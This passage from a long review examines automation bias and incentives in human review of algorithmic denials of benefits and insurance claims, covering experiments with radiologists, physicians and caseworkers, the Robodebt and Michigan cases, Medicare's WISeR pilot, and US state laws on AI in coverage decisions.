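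The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which radiologists did no better. Twenty-seven of them sorted mammograms into standard categories with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often participants in the two experiments were right.

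| Reviewers | With a correct suggestion | With a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits caseworkers | 72.9% | 18.5% |
| Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Part of each gap exists because correct suggestions improved accuracy, since caseworkers scored only 38% without suggestions. More experienced radiologists were misled less often, but even the most experienced misjudged more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion. Review by a qualified physician is therefore a weaker safeguard than insurers' assurances imply, even if the physician does look at each case.

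### Two rates from the same reviewers

Studies report very different rates of automation bias, partly because they divide by different totals. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 questions each. The physicians then saw an answer from CORA, a language model that cites medical sources, and could change their own. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones.

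In 48 of the 736 decisions, the physician started with the right answer and CORA gave a wrong one. Physicians abandoned the right answer in 17 of these:

- As a share of all decisions: 17 ÷ 736 = 2%
- As a share of decisions in which wrong advice threatened a right answer: 17 ÷ 48 = 35%

The 2% depends heavily on how often the machine is wrong, so almost any reviewer will look careful if the system is accurate. For someone whose claim the software has wrongly marked for denial, the 35% matters more.

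### Time pressure and workload

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested how time pressure affected 28 pathology experts' use of AI advice. The experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with an AI estimate. They had a time limit for half of the images. In about 7% of assessments, wrong AI advice led an expert to abandon a correct judgement. Under the time limit, these errors were no more common but were larger, and the experts relied more on the AI's estimate.

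The experiment also measured anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has been given. A common measure is the weight of advice:

weight = (final estimate − initial estimate) ÷ (advice − initial estimate)

A weight of 0 means the person ignored the advice, and 1 means they adopted it completely. If a nurse thinks a patient needs 24 more days of care, sees a forecast of 14 and settles on 19, the weight is (19 − 24) ÷ (14 − 24) = 0.5. Rosbach and colleagues cite research in which people gave advice an average weight of about 0.3, and a study in which general practitioners assessing cancer risk gave AI advice a weight of about 0.54.

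Averaging one's own estimate with the machine's can be reasonable if the machine's advice is independent and well intentioned. But if a forecast is consistently too short, a nurse who gives it a weight of 0.5 will carry half of its error into every estimate, even without ever copying it.

Some earlier experiments found that people relied more on automation when hurried, while others found that they relied on it less. The evidence on mental load is more consistent. A 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, which *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) summarises, found that people are especially likely to skip their own checks when they have a lot to attend to. People also defer more when a recommendation is hard to verify, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education. A reviewer who has a long nursing record to read might therefore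 defer to a forecast even with a fairly generous amount of time.

These experiments do not cover anything like the 1.2 seconds per claim that ProPublica reported for PxDx.

### When errors are rare

A reviewer who has seen hundreds of correct recommendations in a row has less reason to check the next one. Dratsch and colleagues relied on this effect by starting their experiment with ten correct suggestions. People tend to trust a system less after seeing it repeat a mistake.

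The caseworkers in Los Angeles did not adjust in this way. They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their agreement did not differ significantly between good and bad chatbots. Their estimates of the chatbot's accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy, with a correlation of 0.04, where 1 would be a perfect match. Gosciak and colleagues conclude that agreement depended mainly on a person's general willingness to agree. As far as the published design shows, nobody told the caseworkers whether an answer had been right. Claims reviewers may also get little feedback.

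Experiments are poorly suited to studying very rare errors. If 1% of suggestions were wrong, someone answering 45 questions would probably see no wrong ones, so researchers include wrong suggestions far more often than that. The 30% error rate in the mammogram experiment is probably much higher than most reviewers would see with a well-tested tool. But the rate in Michigan was higher still, where 44% of the unappealed fraud findings that had gone through an investigator were wrong. Complacency after a long run of good results is therefore unlikely to explain why investigators there missed errors.

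### Seeing the recommendation first or second

One proposed remedy is to make reviewers record their own judgment before they see the machine's recommendation. Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* cites experiments, including one by Green and Chen, in which this improved joint decisions. In a later trial by Everett and colleagues, reported in *AI Consilium* (2026), AI improved doctors' diagnoses compared with conventional resources whether it gave its opinion first or second, which suggests that the order may matter less than expected. The dermatology physicians all answered first, but they still abandoned 35% of the right answers that CORA contradicted.

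Hiding the recommendation from reviewers is also hard in many adverse decisions. PxDx sent medical directors only the claims that had failed its check, and Michigan's investigators received only cases that the computer had flagged. Even if the screen had hidden the recommendation, the reviewers could have inferred it from receiving the case. Hiding it effectively would require mixing in cases the software had approved.

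### Explanations and citations

An explanation could help a reviewer find the faulty step, but it can also make a wrong answer more convincing. Chanda and colleagues asked physicians whether CORA's citations supported its answer. When CORA was wrong and the physician had been right, the result depended on that judgement:

- If no citation seemed to support CORA, physicians kept their right answer in 23 of 25 cases (92%).
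- If at least one did, they kept it in 8 of 23 (35%).

Relying on the citations was generally sensible. CORA was right on 93% of the questions where a majority of physicians found a supporting citation, and on 66% of the others. The problem was the minority of answers that were wrong but had plausible sources. The counts behind these figures are small, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, so some of the difference may come from harder questions.

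Other experiments also give little support for using explanations as a safeguard. According to *AI Consilium*, Jabbour and colleagues found that systematically biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate and that adding visual explanations did not remove the effect. Green cites studies in which explanations increased people's trust in wrong recommendations, and one in which even explanations unrelated to how the algorithm worked had this effect.

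Two studies from 2026 are more encouraging. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) tested an assistant with citations on people checking whether cases met the requirements for a default judgment, which a court can enter against someone who has not responded to a lawsuit. Accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, and review time fell by more than a quarter. In *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026), participants chose the legal provision that applied to illegal online content. When the AI was wrong, people using an "evaluative" design, which presents evidence for and against the options, chose correctly 28 percentage points more often than people who received a conventional explanation. Both tools may have worked because they helped people do the checking themselves, whereas an explanation that only justifies the machine's answer gives a busy reviewer another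 reason to stop checking.

### Effort, rewards and accountability

Disagreeing with a machine often takes more work than agreeing, and that extra work alone can lead people to accept more errors. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants who also had to correct any figure they marked as wrong accepted more wrong figures than the rest. A bonus for accuracy had no consistent effect. People's attitudes mattered more than their demographic characteristics or the bonus, and sceptics of AI caught more errors than enthusiasts.

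The extra work in this experiment was trivial compared with getting a manager's approval, which a consultancy proposed requiring of Michigan examiners who wanted to reject the software's suggestion. It still changed participants' behaviour, even though they had no supervisor to displease.

Earlier research found that social accountability, the expectation of having to justify oneself to other people, reduces automation bias. The effect probably depends on what reviewers have to justify. Having to defend every decision gives them a reason to check carefully, but Sterz and colleagues pointed out that reviewers who must defend only their overrides can be discouraged from making them. Wagner warned that a reviewer may be there to take the blame, and Green gives an example. After Detroit police arrested a man because of an incorrect facial recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative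 work, although he had acknowledged that the technology was wrong 96% of the time.

### The child-welfare screeners who caught errors

The best-known evidence that people can review machine recommendations effectively comes from call screeners in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who decide whether to investigate reports of child abuse or neglect. From August 2016, they saw a risk score from 1 to 20 based on the family's administrative records. The county later discovered that a technical fault had caused some scores to be miscalculated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) compared the scores that screeners saw with those they should have seen.

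The screeners used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they sent almost 60% for investigation if the correct score was higher, and about 30% otherwise. The investigations suggest they chose well. More than half of the families whose displayed scores had been too low later received services, compared with 15% of the others in that range.

The highest scores carried a "mandatory" label, and screeners needed a supervisor's approval to close those cases without an investigation. They still closed 34% of them this way, and 43% of the cases that had been labeled by mistake.

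The screeners heard the original call, had access to the records behind the score and time to check them, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues consider these advantages likely reasons for the result but could not test them separately. They also wonder whether staff who had always worked with the score would do as well. Robodebt and PxDx reviewers had much less to work with.

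The study offers limited reassurance about adverse decisions. The screeners were good at spotting scores that were too low, which corresponds to avoiding omission errors. A score that is too high is closer to a false debt or a wrongly flagged claim, and outside the highest range the screeners showed no similarly clear ability to correct those. Even when the "mandatory" label was a mistake, 57% of cases were investigated, though some of those investigations may have been justified for other reasons, since a correctly calculated score is still only an estimate.

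### Reviewers who override good advice

In other settings, people have made decisions worse by departing from the machine's recommendations. *Prediction versus Discretion* (Rambjer, 2025) examines Sweden's public employment service, where an algorithm recommends extra support for jobseekers at high risk of long-term unemployment. Caseworkers can override the recommendation if they record a reason. Because the booking system assigned jobseekers to caseworkers roughly at random, Rambjer could estimate what would have happened if caseworkers had always followed the algorithm.

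The caseworkers were worse than the algorithm at directing support to the people who needed it most. Among jobseekers they left to search alone, the employment rate was 1.3 percentage points lower than it would have been under the algorithm, and only 20% of caseworkers beat it. Poor judgement does not seem to fully explain this, because when caseworkers wrote that someone was likely to find work without help, they were right more often than random selection would have been. Rambjer concludes that many deviations from the algorithm's recommendations probably served other aims.

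Caseworkers in Los Angeles also ignored good advice, getting only 65% of the hard questions right even when every suggestion was correct. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) likewise found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average.

People may also accept advice selectively, following it more readily when it fits what they already believe. In experiments with predictions of teachers' performance, participants showed no general tendency to defer to an algorithm over contrary evidence. They were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, and whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert made no significant difference. Green cites evidence that US judges often made harsher decisions about Black defendants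 than about white defendants with the same risk score, but the Allegheny study found no sign that screeners' use of the score had widened racial differences. Selective acceptance is a particular concern with fraud flags, because a reviewer might clear some people and uphold the flags on others for reasons unrelated to their files.

Reviewers can therefore rely on a machine too much or too little. De-Arteaga and colleagues observe that studies finding too much reliance have mostly used tasks with an answer that someone could in principle verify, such as a diagnosis, while studies finding too little have mostly used forecasts. Checking a welfare debt is more like making a diagnosis, while estimating the length of a nursing home stay is a forecast, so results from one kind of task may not hold for the other.

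### Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green uses this research to challenge laws and policies that rely on human oversight. Some require only that a decision not be fully automated, which an organisation can satisfy with a token reviewer. Others let staff override the algorithm, but people often use this discretion badly. The most demanding policies require "meaningful" oversight, which usually means that the reviewer can disagree with the system, understands it and considers all the relevant information. Green argues that the first two kinds of policy do not reliably improve decisions, and that meaningful oversight is very hard to achieve because automation bias persists even after people are trained and explicitly told to verify the system's output.

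Judging whether a prediction is good can also be harder than making one. In two experiments on risk scores, Green and Chen found that people were typically wrong about when to depart from an algorithm's advice, even when the advice made them more accurate overall. In a third, the scores led participants to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations, which they could do without realising it.

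Green also objects that a promise of human oversight makes a flawed system easier to defend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the trial court would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green points out that this reasoning is contradictory, since a score is useful only if it can change decisions, and then it has to be good enough to do so.

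Later experiments support Green's claim that people struggle to tell good advice from bad. Adding a person can still help, since physicians rejected about two-thirds of the wrong answers that conflicted with their own right ones, and the Allegheny screeners corrected a serious fault. Green acknowledges the Allegheny result and leaves open how much better-designed oversight could achieve. The evidence is strongest against assuming that a group of reviewers will catch errors without testing that group.

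### How much psychology can explain

Experiments leave out much of the workload and pressure that reviewers face on the job. The caseworkers' 45 questions took about half an hour at the median pace, and the dermatology physicians answered 16 questions each. One Cigna medical director reportedly handled 121,000 PxDx cases in two months. Participants had no quotas and did not risk their pay or jobs by disagreeing with a recommendation, whereas naviHealth staff allegedly had to keep patients' stays within 1% of a forecast. Reviewers under such pressure may well catch fewer errors than participants in an experiment.

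Some differences work in the other direction. A real decision can matter more to a reviewer than a test question, and 37% of the caseworkers failed a demanding attention check. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, found no sign that doctors had copied a language model's assessments into their clinical notes. Staff may also lose interest in a tool. Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers* reports that caseworkers tended to use a benefits chatbot less as a 14-week pilot went on, although a medical director whose work arrives as a queue of flagged claims cannot choose to use the tool less.

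Automation bias can explain a failed review only if the reviewer could have reached a different answer. That was mostly impossible for Robodebt staff who had only a yearly income total, Michigan employees bound by the logic trees and, if ProPublica's figures are right, Cigna's doctors. Even reviewers with no automation bias would have changed few outcomes in their place.

Psychology probably explains more where someone studies a file after seeing a score or a forecast, as Dutch benefits officials did and naviHealth's coordinators do. Even there, the experiments point more to weakened review than to no review. When the suggestion was wrong, radiologists still rated between 20% and 46% of the mammograms correctly. If an organisation's reviewers change almost nothing even though many recommendations are wrong, deference to the machine is unlikely to be the only cause. That inference is less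 certain because no one has followed reviewers for months, and the habit of agreeing could grow with every batch.

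## The incentives that turn review into a formality

In the experiments, nobody profited when a reviewer missed an error. But an insurer that wrongly denies a claim saves the cost of the treatment, and an agency that raises a false debt may collect money, unless someone makes them reverse the decision. The same insurer or agency also decides how many reviewers to employ, what they see and how to judge their work.

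### A model of when review pays

In the illustrative model below, a payer that cares only about money must decide whether to have a person examine each denial before it goes out.

- *V*: what a wrong denial saves the payer
- *a*: the probability that the patient appeals a wrong denial
- *r*: the probability that the appeal succeeds
- *h*: the extra cost of a reversal, such as staff time, on top of paying the claim
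- *c*: the cost of reviewing one case
- *p*: the share of denials that are wrong
- *d*: the share of wrong denials that review catches

If a wrong denial goes out, the payer can expect to pay *a·r*·(*V* + *h*), because it pays only when the patient appeals and wins. If a reviewer catches the mistake first, the payer pays *V* straight away. Review therefore pays for itself only if:

*p·d*·[*a·r*·(*V* + *h*) − *V*] > *c*

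Suppose *V* is $10,000, *a* is 0.12 and *r* is 0.8. Unless *h* exceeds about $94,000, the expression in square brackets is negative and even free review would lose the payer money. If *h* is $500, each mistake that a reviewer corrects costs the payer $10,000 now instead of an expected $1,008 later. Suppose also that 13% of denials are wrong, as in the inspector general's 2019 sample, and that review catches half of them. Free review would then cost the payer about $584 per denial, and more if reviewers caught a larger share of the mistakes.

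The table shows how large *h* would have to be in some of the situations already described. For the two kinds of facility, *V* is roughly what a stay costs traditional Medicare.

| Denial | *V* | Appealed | Reversed | Extra cost of a reversal needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | $10,000 | 12% | 80% | $94,000 |
| Skilled nursing admission | $16,000 | 18% | 95% | $78,000 |
| Long-term acute care admission | $43,000 | 36% | 36% | $289,000 |
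| Blood test denied through PxDx | $350 | 5% | 80% (assumed) | $8,400 |

These appeal rates cover all denials, and wrongly denied patients may appeal and win more often than others. But even if half of them appealed and every appeal succeeded, *h* would have to be larger than the claim.

Most of what the model omits would make review more worthwhile. Regulators can fine an insurer, and it can lose members if it gets a bad reputation. Doctors have professional duties and may refuse to sign what they have not read. In a self-funded plan the employer keeps the saving, so *V* may be close to zero for the insurer that runs the plan, though keeping clients' costs down may win it business. A patient who goes without care may later need a hospital stay that the insurer has to cover. Reviewing approvals can also stop payments the insurer doesn't owe, but it doesn't help patients who were wrongly denied.

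Laws and contracts often require a clinician to review denials, whether or not the review is profitable for the payer. A payer motivated only by money would choose the cheapest review that met the requirement.

### Errors that nobody appeals

The evidence for this incentive is strongest in Robodebt, where the department accepted individual losses at the tribunal rather than risk a published ruling on its method. Michigan's agency also collected money on wrong fraud findings that nobody had appealed, but that does not prove that officials relied on claimants not appealing.

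The evidence about insurers is weaker. Cigna's estimate that 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial could have been part of a profit calculation, or a forecast of how many staff it would need to handle appeals. The claim that Humana concedes late appeals to protect its use of nH Predict is still an allegation.

Nearly every payer gains from unappealed mistakes, so this incentive cannot explain why wrong decisions were much more common in Michigan than in the Medicare Advantage sample. In the Dutch case, parents could appeal but had little chance of success while the strict interpretation applied. The effect for a payer is the same as if few people appealed, because the model depends only on *a* multiplied by *r*.

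### Savings promised in advance

Robodebt is again by far the best-documented case, because the government had put the savings in its budget before it knew how many discrepancies were real debts. Cigna's 2014 presentation forecast savings from adding a test to PxDx, but nothing published shows that managers had to achieve those savings. Financial pressure gave Michigan's agency a reason to look harder for overpayments, but it is not evidence that the agency had a savings target.

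UnitedHealth must hand over records that include its projected savings on care after a hospital stay. The company had argued that normal profit maximisation cannot prove bad faith, according to *Estate of Gene B. Lokken v. UnitedHealth Group* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026). The records would be more damaging if they showed that managers had tightened reviews whenever denials fell short of the forecast.

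### Speed targets

A manager who demands faster reviews lowers *c*, but usually lowers *d* as well. If the reported figures are right, Cigna's batch signing is strong evidence that reviews were fast. It is weaker evidence that reviewers had a speed target, because the former medical director who alleged pressure to work fast handled other kinds of cases.

The CVS documents obtained by the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations forecast a heavier workload for reviewers, but do not show whether it led to more mistakes. Staffing figures from naviHealth suggest that its doctors had minutes rather than seconds for each case, so extreme haste is less likely to explain any mistakes there.

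Speed targets cannot explain Michigan's automatic fraud findings or most of Robodebt's online debts, because no one reviewed them. Nobody has established how long officials spent on each file in the Dutch case or in Michigan's staff-assisted findings.

### Penalties for disagreeing

naviHealth's reported 1% target, and the alleged discipline of staff who departed from the forecast, would be the strongest example of this incentive if a court found the allegations to be true. Some managers in Poland's employment offices did discourage or forbid overrides, but it is unclear whether Michigan adopted its consultants' proposal to require a manager's approval for them.

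Review can still be more than a formality when staff need permission to overrule the machine. Allegheny County's screeners needed permission to close "mandatory" cases without an investigation, and they still closed about a third of them. How a supervisor reacts probably matters more. Staff can disagree at little risk if they expect a supervisor to consider their reasons, but every disagreement counts against them if they have a target based on the machine's output.

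Cigna's medical directors could approve a batch of PxDx denials in seconds, while examining even one patient's record would have taken far longer. Cigna may therefore not have needed to penalise directors for rejecting denials, and there is no direct evidence that it did.

### Contractors paid from savings: Medicare's WISeR pilot

Since 1 January 2026, private technology companies have reviewed requests for certain treatments in traditional Medicare and earned money from the ones they refuse. The pilot, called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), covers Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, with one company per state. It is due to run until the end of 2031.

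Traditional Medicare's usual payment system has the opposite bias. Doctors earn more by providing more services, which can encourage unnecessary treatment. *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* (AcademyHealth and Yaver, 2026) acknowledges this, although it criticizes the pilot. The services in WISeR include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds. KFF's *Examining the Potential Impact of Medicare’s New WISeR Model* reports that spending on skin substitutes ranged from $143 per person in Ohio to $674 in Oklahoma, compared with $310 nationwide. Differences in price and in use each explain part of that gap. The USC Schaeffer Center notes that prior authorization could protect patients from unnecessary treatment but could also delay care they need.

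#### The clinician's review and the payment formula

A doctor who wants to provide one of these services can ask the contractor for approval first. The contractor assesses the request with software and its own clinicians, normally within three days. CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* requires a licensed clinician to conduct a medical review and confirm that the request does not meet Medicare's criteria before the contractor refuses it. If the doctor doesn't ask first, the contractor reviews the claim after treatment but before Medicare pays.

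The formula for a refused request appears in CMS's *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026):

payment = regional benchmark × (1 − discount) × 25% × quality multiplier

The regional benchmark is the average amount Medicare recently paid in the area when a patient had the service. The discount is the share of claims for that service in the state that Medicare denied as medically unnecessary in 2025. It is meant to keep contractors from earning money on savings Medicare was already making. The quality multiplier is 100%, 95% or 90%, depending on the contractor's score for accuracy, timeliness and similar measures.

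Suppose the benchmark is $10,000, the discount is 10% and the multiplier is 95%:

$10,000 × 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.95 = $2,137.50

The contractor would earn nothing for approving the same request. Medicare reimburses its regular contractors for the cost of their reviews, according to Hanson's November 2026 Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. *CMS Payment Model Navigator*, a law firm's guide, says WISeR's payments depart from prior authorization laws, which generally restrict pay based on coverage decisions.

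#### How well the safeguards offset the incentive

CMS pays the contractor only once for each patient and service, however many times the doctor resubmits the request. The contractor must review every resubmission at its own expense. It loses the payment if it approves a resubmission within 120 days, or if the patient or doctor later wins an appeal. These rules give contractors a reason to get the first decision right, particularly when they expect the doctor to persist.

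They give less protection to patients whose doctors give up. In the example, suppose that a reversal costs the contractor $200 in extra work as well as the lost payment. Correcting a wrong refusal before it goes out would then pay only if the contractor expected more than 91% of such refusals to be reversed later:

$2,137.50 ÷ ($2,137.50 + $200) = 91%

Formal appeals are also hard to reach. No one can appeal a refused request until the doctor has provided the treatment, billed Medicare and received a denial, so someone has to risk paying for the treatment first. In the meantime, the doctor can resubmit the request and ask to discuss it with one of the contractor's clinicians.

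The quality multiplier is a weak deterrent because a contractor with the worst score still receives 90% of the full payment. That contractor could make up the difference by issuing about 11% more refusals that qualify for payment. CMS can impose stronger sanctions, including withholding payment and ending the contract, and it says it regularly audits decisions.

#### Results from the first months

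The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued and obtained records showing that two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months. One contractor, Virtix, refused more requests than it approved. Hanson reports that CMS wrote to Virtix in March about "denial patterns that raise questions".

In Texas, by contrast, about 62% of requests pass on first submission, and the figure rises to 84% after review by a physician at the contractor, Cohere Health, according to PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States*. Physicians therefore approved about 22 of every 38 requests that did not pass at first, or 58%. Some of these may have been resubmissions with better records, and the software may only have marked requests as needing review, so 58% is not necessarily the rate at which physicians overrode the software. But physicians who approve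 more than half of the doubtful cases are clearly affecting outcomes, even though Cohere earns nothing from those approvals.

Healthcare Dive compares the Texas figures with Medicare Advantage, where insurers approved 92% of requests at least in part. But those insurers also require approval for many routine services, whereas CMS chose the WISeR services because it suspected overuse. Traditional Medicare's earlier prior authorization programmes may be a fairer comparison. They denied 22.9% of requests in fiscal year 2024, more than the 16% left without approval in Texas.

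The first study of treatment rates compared the six pilot states with the rest of the country. Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) reports that in the first six months, patients in those states received steroid injections 15% less often than expected and the other targeted services studied nearly 20% less often. The differences shrank after the first three months. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) reports no significant change in the use of services outside the pilot. This makes a general fall in treatment a less likely cause. Levin-Scherz also notes that the data were not limited to Medicare patients, so the effect on people the pilot covers may have been larger.

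The researchers could not tell whether the missing treatments were wasteful or necessary. The fall in treatments also doesn't show that the payment formula influenced reviewers, because contractors earn nothing when a doctor decides not to request or provide a treatment. Some of the early fall may have come from delays. New Jersey's contractor had 459 cases waiting for a decision letter in February, and one request in the pilot went unanswered for 83 days.

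WISeR is therefore strong evidence that a government can write an incentive to deny care into a contract, but not yet evidence that the incentive turns clinicians' review into a formality. All six companies are paid under the same formula, so they can't be compared with similar companies paid under a different one. CMS could test the incentive's effect by paying some contractors for the cost of review instead, and having independent doctors examine a random sample of denials from both groups.

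In June 2026, Democrats in Congress asked CMS for more data on the WISeR pilot (Olsen, 2026, *Democrats push for more data on Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). In July, the Senate voted 46–50 against taking up a resolution to repeal it. The spending law that keeps WISeR running expires on 11 December, which gives opponents another chance to end the pilot.

The other cases offer little evidence about contractor pay. The inspector general found that naviHealth denied a larger share of requests for nursing facility admission than insurers that reviewed requests themselves, but other contractors denied a smaller share. The figures do not show how insurers paid each contractor. In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, government agencies were responsible for the harmful decisions, which suggests that review can fail without this incentive.

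### The reviewer as a "moral crumple zone"

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, applied the idea to people who protect an automated system by taking the blame when it fails, even though they had little control over it. The paper draws on cases such as the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, and on their media coverage.

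A reviewer's signature can be valuable to an institution even if the reviewer never reads the file. This could explain why the payer in the model would employ reviewers even though it loses money when they catch mistakes. Cigna used the signature as a legal defence when it tried to have the PxDx case dismissed, though it was largely unsuccessful on this point.

The evidence that reviewers take the blame is much weaker. The best example is from policing, where Detroit's police chief blamed investigators after an incorrect facial recognition match. The patients suing over PxDx and nH Predict are suing the companies, not the doctors who signed the denials. Michigan claimants sued agency supervisors personally, but the appeals court ruled in the supervisors' favour. After Robodebt, the royal commission and the disciplinary process focused mainly on senior officials, though frontline employees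 had to deal with callers in distress.

In Robodebt and Michigan, blame first fell on the people who received the decisions. The systems treated missing replies or records as signs that these people had failed to report income or had lied. Elish's idea therefore only partly fits these cases, because the people blamed were not operating the systems.

### Rival explanations

Light review can be good management, because a doctor who spends half an hour on a claim that plainly fails a sound rule has less time for a difficult case. WISeR includes a form of triage. Doctors who have at least 90% of their requests approved, on a minimum of ten, can skip prior authorization, and the contractor may request records to check no more than ten of their claims a year. Review is therefore lightest where patients have least to lose. PxDx also paid most claims automatically, but the claims doctors signed quickly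 were denials. Triage would explain those quick denials well if Cigna had sampled them and found few mistakes, but it has not published such a check. Triage does not explain Michigan's automatic fraud findings well, because most of the unappealed ones were wrong.

Harsh law explains much of the Dutch scandal, because officials who followed the strict interpretation of the law would have demanded the whole benefit back even if their employer had no financial motive. It does not explain Robodebt, where the department ignored a legal requirement for evidence of fortnightly income. It is also an unlikely explanation for wrong Medicare Advantage denials, because federal reviewers called a denial wrong when the request met Medicare's coverage rules.

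Ordinary human limits would affect reviewers even in an institution with no financial interest in the result. The experiments show that people often accept bad advice, which may be enough to explain some mistakes by reviewers who studied a case after seeing a forecast or a score. But these limits should cause wrong approvals as well as wrong denials. If an insurer's reviewers accepted the software's wrong approvals as often as its wrong denials, automation bias would be the simpler explanation. If they carefully checked recommendations to pay but signed recommendations to deny without reading them, incentives would be a more plausible explanation. None of the lawsuits has yet produced the figures needed for this comparison.

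Many of the failures probably began with poor design. Michigan's logic trees treated a lack of response as fraud, and Robodebt's software sometimes counted the same earnings twice. WISeR started only six months after CMS announced it, and the New Jersey and Arizona contractors blamed their early problems largely on the rush. Ohio's contractor, Innovaccer, told CMS that its software would not be ready and that it planned to approve every request until the software was ready. Innovaccer would have lost payments for refusals under that plan, so a desire to deny care is unlikely to explain it.

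A design fault is a less convincing explanation once an institution knows about the fault and keeps it. Michigan turned off its automatic fraud findings after about two years, when staff raised the problem. Robodebt's averaging lasted more than four years despite repeated warnings, partly because of the promised savings. It is too early to judge WISeR on this. If Virtix still refuses an unusually large share of requests after fixing its technical problems, and independent reviewers find that many of the refused requests met Medicare's criteria, the rushed start will no longer be a good explanation.

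## Legal duties of human review and how to test compliance

When careful review costs a payer money, the payer has little reason to provide more than the law requires. Some rules require a reviewer with particular qualifications, and several also require the reviewer to consider the individual case. This second duty protects people only if a regulator or court can check whether reviewers fulfill it.

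### US rules on insurers' reviewers

Medicare Advantage plans may use software to help decide coverage, but CMS told them in 2024 that they are still responsible for making sure the software follows the rules. They must base decisions about medical necessity on each patient's circumstances. An algorithm that relies on a larger data set instead of the patient's history, the doctor's recommendations or the clinical notes does not comply. A plan therefore can't end someone's nursing care based only on a forecast drawn from other patients' stays. A health care professional must review any denial on medical grounds, and the Indiana Hospital Association notes that clinicians who review prior authorization requests need expertise in the relevant field.

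These rules require more than a signature, but they don't specify how a plan should prove that the reviewer read the notes. CMS enforces them, partly through audits. In 2022, after finding denials that broke Medicare's rules, HHS OIG recommended that CMS update its audit protocols. Patients have more trouble enforcing the rules, which is partly why the UnitedHealth and Humana plaintiffs are suing over their contracts.

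For employer plans, ERISA requires a "full and fair" review of every claim. No regulation or guidance explains what this means when software is involved, according to KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026). The US Department of Labor has enforced the duty in at least one similar case. It alleged that a large claims administrator had automatically denied claims in bulk without assessing medical necessity for each one. The case ended in a settlement that created a fund for the affected patients, so no court decided whether bulk denial breaks the rule.

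*California SB 1120* (2024) is more explicit. Since January 2025, software may not deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may do so, after considering the patient's history and the treating doctor's recommendation. The state's Department of Managed Health Care and Department of Insurance enforce the law, and a wilful violation by a health plan is a crime.

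By April 2026, nine states had laws specifically about AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights. Illinois requires a "clinical peer" to make any denial based on medical necessity, and Texas lets its insurance commissioner inspect an automated system at any time. RISE's *AI health insurance laws* describes two newer laws that rely more on disclosure. Washington's law, in force since June 2026, requires annual reports on denials made with AI. From January 2027, Utah will require insurers to publish approval and denial statistics and to base denials on the reviewer's independent medical judgment. Regulators will find it much easier to check whether an insurer published its statistics than whether a doctor's judgment was independent.

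State laws also leave many patients out. The law professor Daniel Schwarcz pointed out in KFF Health News' *Red and blue states alike want to limit AI in insurance* that states cannot regulate self-insured plans, which cover most workers with employer insurance. Most of the laws also apply only to judgments about medical necessity, so an insurer may not have to involve a clinician when it denies a service because the plan excludes it.

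### Federal attempts to override state AI laws

In 2025, Republicans in Congress tried and failed to pass a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. An executive order that December set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy. The National Health Law Program's *Federal AI Policy Threatens Prior Authorization Reform* argues that an executive order cannot itself override state laws, though the threat of a lawsuit may still discourage states from passing AI laws.

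Congress could override these state laws. The Trump administration has asked Congress to replace "cumbersome" state AI laws with national standards, while leaving states their general powers to prevent fraud and protect consumers. KFF notes that the proposal contains few details and does not mention insurance reviews. A law like SB 1120 could count as either AI regulation or ordinary consumer protection.

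Little had come of this by mid-2026. Holland & Knight (2026) reported in May that Congress had not passed any significant law on AI in health care. According to Manatt Health's *Q2 2026 AI Policy and Health Care* (2026), the order probably contributed to a lawsuit in Colorado, and the state then repealed and rewrote its broader law on AI and consumers. The Justice Department had taken no other action.

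### Article 22 and the drivers Uber dismissed

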